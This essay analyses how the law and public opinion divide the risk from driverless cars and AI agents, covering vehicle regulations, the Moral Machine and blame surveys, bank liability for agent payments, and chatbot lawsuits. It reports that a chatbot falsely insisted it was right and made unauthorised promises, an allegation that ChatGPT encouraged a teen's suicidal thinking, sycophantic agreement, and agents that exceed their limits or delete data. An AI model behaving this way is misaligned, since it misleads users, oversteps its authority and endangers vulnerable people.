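If a car cuts in two seconds before a collision would occur, at a closing speed of 60 km/h, a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid it, but a shuttle with standing passengers does not have to. The regulation allows some extra danger to the driver who cut in so that the shuttle's passengers are less likely to fall. It makes the opposite choice for pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttle must be able to brake for them at 6 m/s² even with people standing, so its passengers bear the risk of a fall.

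The rules also cover the pedestrian in the standard crash. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at walking pace. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact, so a car that approaches the van at 50 km/h and hits her at 30 km/h meets the requirement. Approaching more slowly would protect her better but would add a little time at every parked van. The EU is stricter where slowing down causes almost no delay. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars that park themselves to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path.

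Another approach replaces the comparison with a human by formal rules of good driving. In 2017 researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, although others may still crash into it. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

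The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (B), while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b. For two cars at 72 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance falls to 22 metres.

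The proof is sound, but the safety it proves depends on those assumptions, which also allocate risk. The shorter gap relies on harder braking, which is worse for the passengers and gives the next car behind less time to stop. The rules are most useful to a maker that has to show its design was not defective, but they would not help a German keeper, who is strictly liable.

### Who carries the risk of a handover?

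A Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over, and somebody has to bear the risk while a driver who may have been watching a film turns back to the road. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, the car must keep driving after the request, and if the driver doesn't respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time. The long warning protects the driver from a sudden demand, but the system has to cope with anything it meets over that distance. A manufacturer can prepare for the end of a motorway, which is on the map, much more easily than for a mattress in the road.

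Giving the driver a shorter warning before a handover would move risk from the maker's system to the driver, as would a system that switches off when time runs out. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation, lists a proposal to prevent such shutoffs, attributed to Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group. If too little time remained for a proper transition, the car would have to bring itself to a safe stop instead of handing over. The driver would also have to be in a position to operate the controls, which is a better sign of readiness than a hand resting on the wheel. China's new standard requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver can take over, but Chinese law has not settled who is liable during the handover.

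The automatic stop that engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre also shifts risk from some people to others. Under the EU rules for driverless vehicles, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest possible place. At that rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would take only 64 metres, which helps if something is blocking the road but gives the driver behind less time to react. Stopping in the lane exposes the passengers and the traffic behind to a rear-end crash. Pulling over reduces that danger but may mean crossing a lane that someone else is using.

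China's February 2026 draft of the Level 3 rules favoured the traffic behind a stopping car. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that a car whose driver ignored a takeover request would have to carry out a minimal-risk strategy, which could include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping. Shanghai also limits how long a stranded car can block the road. Under its rules of October 2026, the operator of a driverless test or demonstration vehicle that cannot move must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may supervise only one vehicle, or up to three with permission, which limits how much an operator can save on staff by putting other road users at greater risk.

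Moving out of the road after a crash can be more dangerous than staying still. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after a minor crash, dragging her about six metres.

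## Do people in different countries want risk shared differently?

The Munich engineers who published their planner left its weights open, partly because they thought different countries might want different ones. Such preferences might also explain differences in the law. Perhaps a German pedestrian collects from the keeper's insurer, while a Floridian has to sue, because most people in each place think that is fair. Opinion surveys are the obvious way to find out, but few researchers have asked who should bear a loss. Surveys of millions of people about self-driving cars and AI have mostly covered whom a car should kill in a rare emergency, or whether respondents like the technology.

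### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest of these projects, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve. Either way it kills one to five characters, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

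Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other twelve test six preferences twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether some of the potential victims are passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities, for example

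P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

The difference for age was 0.49, so visitors choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents into three groups. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents from the Eastern cluster favoured the young less than others did. Those from the Southern cluster favoured the young, women and the fit more, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over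 pets.

The differences look larger than they are, because the researchers standardised each preference before they compared countries:

z = (country's score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose that the preference for saving more lives averaged 0.50 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (these numbers are invented). A country at 0.45 would score −1 and a country at 0.55 would score +1. The two would look like opposites on a chart of these scores, although people in both countries strongly prefer to save more lives.

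Among visitors from all three clusters, the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about equally strong, and so was the preference for sparing people crossing legally over jaywalkers. These two preferences matter most for risk allocation, because the first concerns whether the car's user or a bystander bears the danger, and the second resembles comparative fault. The clusters differ mainly over traits such as age, sex and fitness, which German law and the EU's approval rules forbid a driverless car to weigh in an emergency. The clusters also do not match legal boundaries. Spain is in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern one, but the same EU rules apply in both.

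Individual countries differ more than the cluster averages suggest. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because people there see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its visitors' choices differed from Americans' choices. The correlation was 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank on that difference.

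### What if people can refuse to choose?

The Moral Machine does not let visitors choose to treat everyone equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this created the preference for saving some people over others. They surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples roughly representative of each country. Half of the participants had to choose which group a car would save and which it would kill. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% saved the women. The other half could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women. About 80% did so for children and the elderly.

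"Treat equally" sounds kinder than the alternatives because it doesn't mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, therefore reworded this option as a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law. Many people who reject discrimination by sex or status evidently still think a rule-breaker should bear more of the risk.

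In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues note that the less gentle wording cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also cite their own data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who, after finishing a session, adjusted sliders whose midpoint meant equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common choice for sex, fitness and status, but not for age, the number of lives or obeying the law. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers. Even so, the midpoint was also the most common choice between passengers and pedestrians. This preference is close to the EU rule that protecting people outside the car must not rank below protecting those inside.

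Both of Bigman and Gray's samples come from Western, English-speaking countries, so they don't show whether people in China or Brazil would also choose equality. If they would, much of the difference between the three clusters concerns choices that most people would prefer cars not to make.

### One life for several

The same website offered visitors three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. On average across the countries, 81% would divert a runaway trolley onto a side track where it kills one worker instead of five. Support fell to 72% when the one worker's body was what stopped the trolley, and to 51% when someone had to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Support followed this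 order in all 42 countries.

The level of support varied much more than the order. Americans were far more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person. But Americans are among the most willing in the West, while Chinese and Japanese participants are among the least willing in Asia, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West.

People were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in countries where they can easily leave old relationships and form new ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for the scenario in which a trolley is diverted. Earlier research found that people trust someone less if that person would sacrifice one life for five. Where friends are hard to replace, participants may therefore have hidden an unpopular opinion, or social pressure may have changed what they believe. An engineer who used these answers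 to set a planner's weights wouldn't know whether participants had reported their real views.

These dilemmas are relevant to driving software because a planner that minimises total risk will sometimes endanger one uninvolved person to protect several others. People are less likely to support sacrificing one person to save several when that person's death is the means of saving them, which resembles the German ethics commission's distinction between offsetting victims against one another and reducing injuries in general.

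### How dangerous do people think these machines are?

Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2021 World Risk Poll covered about 125,000 people in 121 countries and included a question on whether they would feel safe in a driverless car. Denmark had the highest share who said they would, at 45%, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44%. Indonesia had the lowest, at 8.4%. Denmark and Afghanistan have very different roads, incomes and courts, so regulatory culture is unlikely to explain their similar answers.

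*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. Participants read short statements about what AI might do within ten years and rated the risk, benefit and overall value of each. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100% to +100%.

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, all 71 statements | +3.5% | +18.4% |
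| Benefit, all 71 statements | +21.5% | +7.1% |
| Overall value, all 71 statements | +19.7% | −11.9% |
| Risk, AI drives cars | 0% | 0% |
| Benefit, AI drives cars | +38.5% | +47.2% |
| Risk, AI flies and lands planes | +21.4% | −11.1% |

The Chinese participants were clearly more optimistic about AI overall. But the two groups rated self-driving cars as equally risky, and the Germans saw slightly more benefit in them. The Germans also considered automated planes less risky than the Chinese participants did. A country's general enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to what its people think of a particular machine. The figures for cars and planes are uncertain, though, because each participant rated just 15 of the statements, and only about a dozen people from each country rated each one.

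The Chinese and German participants did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to take risks. When they judged AI's overall value, the Chinese participants gave perceived risk more weight than the Germans did (−0.46 against −0.34 in a regression) and perceived benefit less (0.48 against 0.72). They were still more optimistic because they saw less risk and more benefit, and because something else raised their opinion of AI. Brauner and colleagues suggest that this other factor was trust in the government, which earlier studies had linked to favourable views of AI.

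Larger surveys also suggest that attitudes to AI don't simply reflect a national temperament. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education explained these attitudes better than national culture did. They also cite a study in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German participants but feared it about as much. In a 2025 S&P Global survey of nearly 8,000 prospective car buyers in eight countries, about two-thirds said they were interested in automated features for motorway driving. That survey measured interest in a product, and buyers who want the feature may still expect its maker to pay for crashes.

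*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* is more relevant to risk allocation because it concerns how much danger the public should have to accept. In its studies, people in both China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Participants who were told that the two kinds of car were equally safe still accepted less risk from the self-driving one, mainly because they trusted it less. A car that only just met the UN's benchmark of a competent and careful human driver could fall well short of the safety people wanted.

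### Whom do people blame?

Blame is more closely related to liability than optimism is, although blaming someone is different from wanting them to pay. Most of the cross-national evidence on blame compares China with South Korea. *Human and machine drivers* surveyed 1,657 people in the two countries about a crash modelled on Uber's fatal accident in Arizona. The human was described as supervising the system, as a backup driver or as a passenger, depending on the version. In both countries, the more of the driving the machine did, the less responsible participants held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control.

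People were still held partly responsible for crashes when they had no control over the car. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a paper on responsibility for crashes by fully automated cars, reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, whose cars had each injured a pedestrian in the same way. In both China and South Korea, participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the taxi passenger, although none of the three was driving. German law also makes the owner of a private driverless car pay, as its keeper, but has no such rule for a robotaxi passenger.

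Whom people blame for a crash depends heavily on who made the mistake. Awad and Levine (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control. If only one of them had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. If both had, participants blamed the human more. This gap ranged from about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies to under 3 in the fifth, which had the most participants. In one of the studies, blame for the machine averaged 75.6 when it was driving alone, but only 59.5 when a human was meant to supervise it.

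Case B of the standard crash can involve mistakes by both the driver and the system. In Benavides, the jury assigned McGee, the driver, twice as much fault as Tesla. Awad and Levine suggest that juries could hold makers to too low a standard, and that national rules may work better. A bias toward blaming drivers would reduce what a pedestrian in Florida collects from the carmaker. It would make little difference to a pedestrian in Germany, who collects from the vehicle keeper's insurer.

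Peng Liu's team at Tianjin University compared people's reactions to a crash caused by a vehicle's automated system with their reactions to one caused by the human driver. Participants blamed the system and its maker more than they blamed the human, and thought the victim of the automated system deserved more compensation, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. This is compatible with Awad and Levine's finding that people blame machines less, because they found this only when both drivers had made mistakes, whereas Liu's participants judged a crash with a single cause. Germany's Road Traffic Act happens to fit the participants' view of compensation, because it doubles the cap on damages when an automated driving function causes the harm. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that language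 models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars.

Researchers rarely give participants the option of blaming the regulator. *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019) did include the government, alongside the driver, pedestrian, car, manufacturer and programmer. Even when the car was fully automated, 37.4% of the student participants blamed the driver. Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, asked 1,524 people in China a more useful question, which was how they preferred legal liability to be divided after a crash like Uber's. Neither study presented the same crash to people in the United States, Germany and China, the comparison that would bear most directly on the differences between those countries' laws.

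### Control or connection?

Risk allocation for a software agent depends partly on how much the agent may do without asking. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how much people want AI to do on its own. They theorize that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to control those surroundings, while people in China tend to see themselves as connected to theirs. They expected African Americans to share some of both outlooks.

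The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors a team's meetings, and then described an ideal version of it. The first two rows of the table show average ratings from 1 to 5, and the other rows show the share of each group that chose an option over its opposite.

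| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want the AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want it to interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The groups differ least over control. Group membership explains about 5% of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17% for connection. It explains 33% of the variation in an overall score for how active an AI should be, which includes the last two rows. The Chinese average for control is still well above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants did not want to give up control.

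In the same study, African Americans placed more importance on connection than European Americans did, a difference that a national average would hide. The gap was more than two-fifths as large as the one between European Americans and the Chinese participants. A developer that gave every American user settings based on European Americans' preferences would ignore this difference.

On this evidence, a Chinese user might welcome an agent that rebooks a cancelled flight without asking, while many Americans would want to approve the new fare first. But Ge and colleagues did not ask what should happen when the AI makes an expensive mistake. Someone who wants an independent assistant could still want its developer to cover the losses.

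### Do these attitudes explain the law?

The table sorts the research by how directly it concerns the division of risk.

| What people judged | Does it concern risk allocation? | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians or passengers in an emergency | Yes | Small between the three clusters |
| How safe a self-driving car must be | Yes, because it limits the danger that the public bears | Little between China and South Korea |
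| Blame for a crash | Partly, because blame can guide who pays | Little between China and South Korea |
| Killing one person to save five | Partly, because it sets total harm against one person's safety | Large |
| How much autonomy an AI should have | Indirectly | Large between the United States and China |
| Whether AI is valuable or a driverless car feels safe | No, this is general optimism | Often large |

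The largest differences between countries are mostly on questions that have the least to do with who bears a loss. This is only weak evidence that people agree on who should bear it, because the research on safety and blame mainly compares two neighbouring countries whose traffic laws both make the car's side pay by default.

Few of the samples are representative of a country's population. The Moral Machine attracted people with internet access and an interest in driverless cars, and about a third of those who answered its trolley problems were young, college-educated men. Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own contacts. Ge and colleagues excluded a third of their Chinese participants and a tenth of their European American participants for failing attention checks, but the results were the same with everyone included. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the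 Moral Machine as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

The questions are also hypothetical. In the Moral Machine, everyone's age is known and every outcome is certain to kill someone, whereas a real car's planning software works with small probabilities. People also answer without bearing the consequences. A driver who wants cars to protect pedestrians might feel differently if their own car braked at every parked van, or if they had to pay the premium for unlimited injury cover.

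Translation may be a bigger problem for research on blame than for the Moral Machine. Two bilingual speakers checked each language version of the Moral Machine by translating the text and then translating it back, and the same three clusters appeared among visitors who used only the pictures. In research on blame, a Chinese participant and an American one may be answering different questions, because the Chinese word 责任 can mean responsibility, duty or legal liability.

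Some participants may also be reluctant to criticise AI. The Chinese government promotes it as a national project, and the news media the government controls are mostly positive about it. Participants with doubts have some reason to keep them private, and those who have none may have heard little criticism. Both would make the Chinese public look more willing to bear AI's risks than it is.

Even accurate survey answers would not show whether attitudes shape the law or follow from it. Germans have lived under the keeper's strict liability since 1909, so if they told a researcher that the keeper should pay, they might be describing the rule they know. Attitudes also respond to events. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that trust in the safety of self-driving cars had fluctuated in the United States and Europe, probably because of news about fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars.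 Surveys taken before and after a change in the law would help separate cause from effect, and China's revision of its traffic law is an opportunity to run them. Researchers could describe the standard crash and ask people to divide the $1 million between the driver, the owner, the maker, the insurer, the victim and the state, then repeat the question a few years after the new rules take effect.

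Legislators sometimes depart from public opinion as these studies measure it. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young, even when a slider let them choose equal treatment, but Germany and the EU forbid driverless cars to consider age in an emergency. People in China and South Korea assign some responsibility to a passenger in a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian, but in the standard crash that passenger pays nothing in Florida, Germany or China.

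## Who bears the loss when a chatbot or software agent causes harm?

Someone who lets a software agent use her bank account is in a weaker position than someone who rides in a robotaxi. Suppose she gives an agent her login and asks it to pay her builder $10,000, but it sends the money to the wrong account. The stranger who receives it withdraws it and disappears. He owes her the money under all three legal systems, but she cannot find him, so she has to try the bank or the agent's developer. Because the mistake injured nobody and damaged no property, her loss is pure economic loss, and few of the rules that helped the pedestrian apply.

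### The wrong payment in the United States

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let just any outside agent in. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports that JPMorgan blocks agents it detects using customers' login details, but supports data sharing through open-banking providers, which connect to a bank with the customer's permission. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays a post on X saying Dimon also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give agents access. That shift is uncertain because federal law limits what a bank can make its customers pay.

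JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent can move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that £700 billion could leave low-interest British accounts.

Other banks have also shifted liability to customers in their contracts. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated whatever an agent does with a customer's login as the customer's own act, even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), the bank accepts no duty to check the agent's instructions and makes an exception only where consumer protection law requires one. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms make the customer responsible even if someone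 hacks the agent.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 voids any contract term that waives consumers' rights under it. Under Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50, even if she was careless. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave her login to the person who made it. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. She is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) identifies Regulation E as the rule that makes customers liable when they share a password. Suppose a software agent uses a customer's login to send $10,000 without her approval, and she reports it promptly. She loses the full amount if the exception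 for shared logins covers agents; otherwise she loses $50 and the bank loses $9,950.

Lawyers can argue either way because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An agent is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation. The bank's position is harder to argue if the agent was hacked, because the customer never gave the thief her login. Financial lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

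Recovering the loss from the developer is even harder. American courts generally reject negligence and product liability claims for pure economic loss, so the claim usually has to rest on the contract. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year, whichever was more. In the accident model, a developer that pays only $100 of a $10,000 loss has almost no reason to prevent wrong payments, apart from its reputation. The Korea Daily reports that Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to pay for such accidents. PNC would benefit from that rule, but it makes economic sense because only the developer can improve how its agent chooses a payee.

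### The same payment in Germany

A German bank would normally ask the customer to approve this payment herself. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires two-factor approval, tied to the exact amount and payee, for most online payments. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it does not. If she approves the payment anyway, she has authorised it and bears the loss. If the bank skipped the check and the money went to the wrong payee as a result, the bank must refund her.

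An agent that can operate her phone might give the approval itself. She could then argue that she never consented to the payment, and the bank would have to prove that she did. If it can't, it must refund her by the end of the next business day, minus at most €50, unless she was grossly negligent. It is an open question whether handing an agent both the login and the phone is grossly negligent. If it is, she could lose the whole $10,000, as in the United States.

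Developers can avoid shared logins by obtaining a licence as a payment initiation provider. When a licensed developer's software makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds it first, then recovers the money from the developer if the developer was responsible. A German motor insurer similarly pays the pedestrian and then pursues the carmaker.

Some firms avoid the problem by limiting what the agent can do. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hong reports that users had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits match the approach of European payment law, though one product is not enough evidence that the law caused the design.

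The new product liability directive does not help her against the developer, because it excludes pure economic loss. She could claim the cost of restoring her family photographs if the agent had deleted them, or claim for an illness if it had caused one by switching off her heating. But the wrong payment destroyed no data, since the bank's records accurately show that the money has gone. Financial losses can spread from one business to its customers and then to theirs, so legislators have usually left them to contracts, in which the parties can divide the risk in advance. That justification is weak here, because a consumer cannot negotiate an app's terms.

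German contract law fills part of the gap. If she shows that the agent failed to do what the developer promised and that this caused her loss, courts presume the developer was at fault. The developer's standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, and courts also strike out terms that excuse a breach of the contract's central duties. She therefore has a realistic chance of recovering most of the $10,000 from the developer, while in the United States she might recover no more than $100.

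### Chinese payments and chatbot rulings

If she had been paying an online seller in China, the E-Commerce Law of 2018 would require the payment provider to compensate her for a payment error unless it proved that the error was not its own. The provider would also bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it proved that she was at fault. But the law requires customers to check the payee and keep their passwords safe, so the provider would have a defence if she had given her password to an agent. Chinese developers have restricted agents too. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, stopped its Doubao phone assistant from operating banking and payment apps.

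A tort claim against the developer would probably depend on fault, judging by a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling of December 2025. A man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the promise did not bind the developer, because a chatbot is not a legal person and the developer had not authorised it to make promises.

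The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product and applied ordinary fault liability. It reasoned that a chatbot's answers are not usually very dangerous, that the provider cannot fully control them, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. The company was not at fault because it had warned users about errors and taken the usual technical steps to reduce them, and Liang had not proved a loss. The court's reasoning fits an agent that moves money less well, because its mistakes can cost a user her savings at once. A court might decide that a careful developer would have made the agent ask the user before paying a new recipient.

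Chinese providers can lose cases under fault liability. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, in breach of copyright. The company had given rights holders no way to complain and had not warned users about infringement.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia used reasoning similar to the Hangzhou court's. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings and efforts to reduce errors left no evidence of negligence. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no loss.

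### Does the pattern from cars hold?

| The $10,000 wrong payment | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the bank refund her? | Probably not, because she gave the agent her login | Yes, if she did not authorise the payment and was not grossly negligent | Probably not, if it proves that she was at fault |
| Can she recover from the developer? | Rarely more than the cap in its terms | Often, unless the developer proves that it was not at fault | In tort, only if she proves fault; in contract, it depends on the terms |

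The pattern holds only in part. The German customer is still the best protected, but her advantage is much smaller than the German pedestrian's. In all three places, the person who used the agent bears the loss until she can move it to someone else. A likely reason is that no legislature has made someone strictly liable for an agent and required them to carry insurance, as Germany does with the keeper of a car. If German traffic law protected victims because German law generally does, one might expect customers of software firms to have similar protection.

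### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability can apply when a chatbot contributes to a death, since a death is not a pure economic loss, but only if the chatbot counts as a product. The leading American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

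The EU directive makes a similar distinction by covering software but not information. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because much of its design is how it talks. If a developer trains a model to agree with users and it then agrees with a despairing teenager, the harmful sentence is both expression and the result of a design choice.

No appeals court has reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in other states.

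*Raine v. OpenAI*, in a California state court, raises the same issues. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Tesla likewise blamed the driver's misuse in *Benavides*, and the jury only partly accepted this defense. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025.

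Both companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines went to court. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. The timing suggests the influence of liability more strongly than anything in the carmakers' retreat from Level 3, but regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the changes.

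The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover a mistaken payment, which the EU directive does not. It would also forbid terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and leave states free to pass stronger laws. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow similar claims but override some state AI laws. In the same month, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

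*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) notes that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. The LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Colorado's narrower 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

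### How do jurors divide the fault?

If these suits reach trial, jurors will have to divide fault between companies, users and victims. Some will also want to blame the AI, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame in an experiment with 199 Americans, each of whom judged two of four invented cases. In one, a voice clone that a user made with AI convinced a couple that someone had been kidnapped. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent that deleted business data.

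Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

Three participants who judged the manuscript case gave the same first answer but different second answers. The last two columns assume a loss of $100,000 and a rule like Florida's, under which each defendant owes only its own percentage of the loss.

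| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Award | Collected if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant 1 moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Participant 2 kept everyone else's fault in proportion, so a party with a first share of s ended up with

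100 · s / (100 − a)

where a is the AI's share. For the victim, this is 100 · 10 / 85, or about 12%. Participant 3 more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the deployer's, which cost the victim $15,000 of the award compared with participant 1. In the few states where any fault by the victim rules out compensation, all three divisions would leave the victim with nothing.

The AI received some fault in 97 of the judgments. In 71 of these (73%), part of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both instead of going entirely to the deployer. Measured against the proportional answer, the shift remained in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because participant 2's method is a reasonable way to redistribute a missing share.

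Even the 27% may be too high. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, as written, the deployer had not contributed to the harm, so a juror who declined to blame it was following the facts. Real jurors would also hear lawyers on both sides and deliberate together.

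Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either of them. Under this rule, Participant 3's victim would get $75,000 from the deployer even if the user had no money. The victim would still lose the $15,000 deducted for their own share of the fault, and in 23 of the 97 judgments the AI's share of the fault moved only to the victim.

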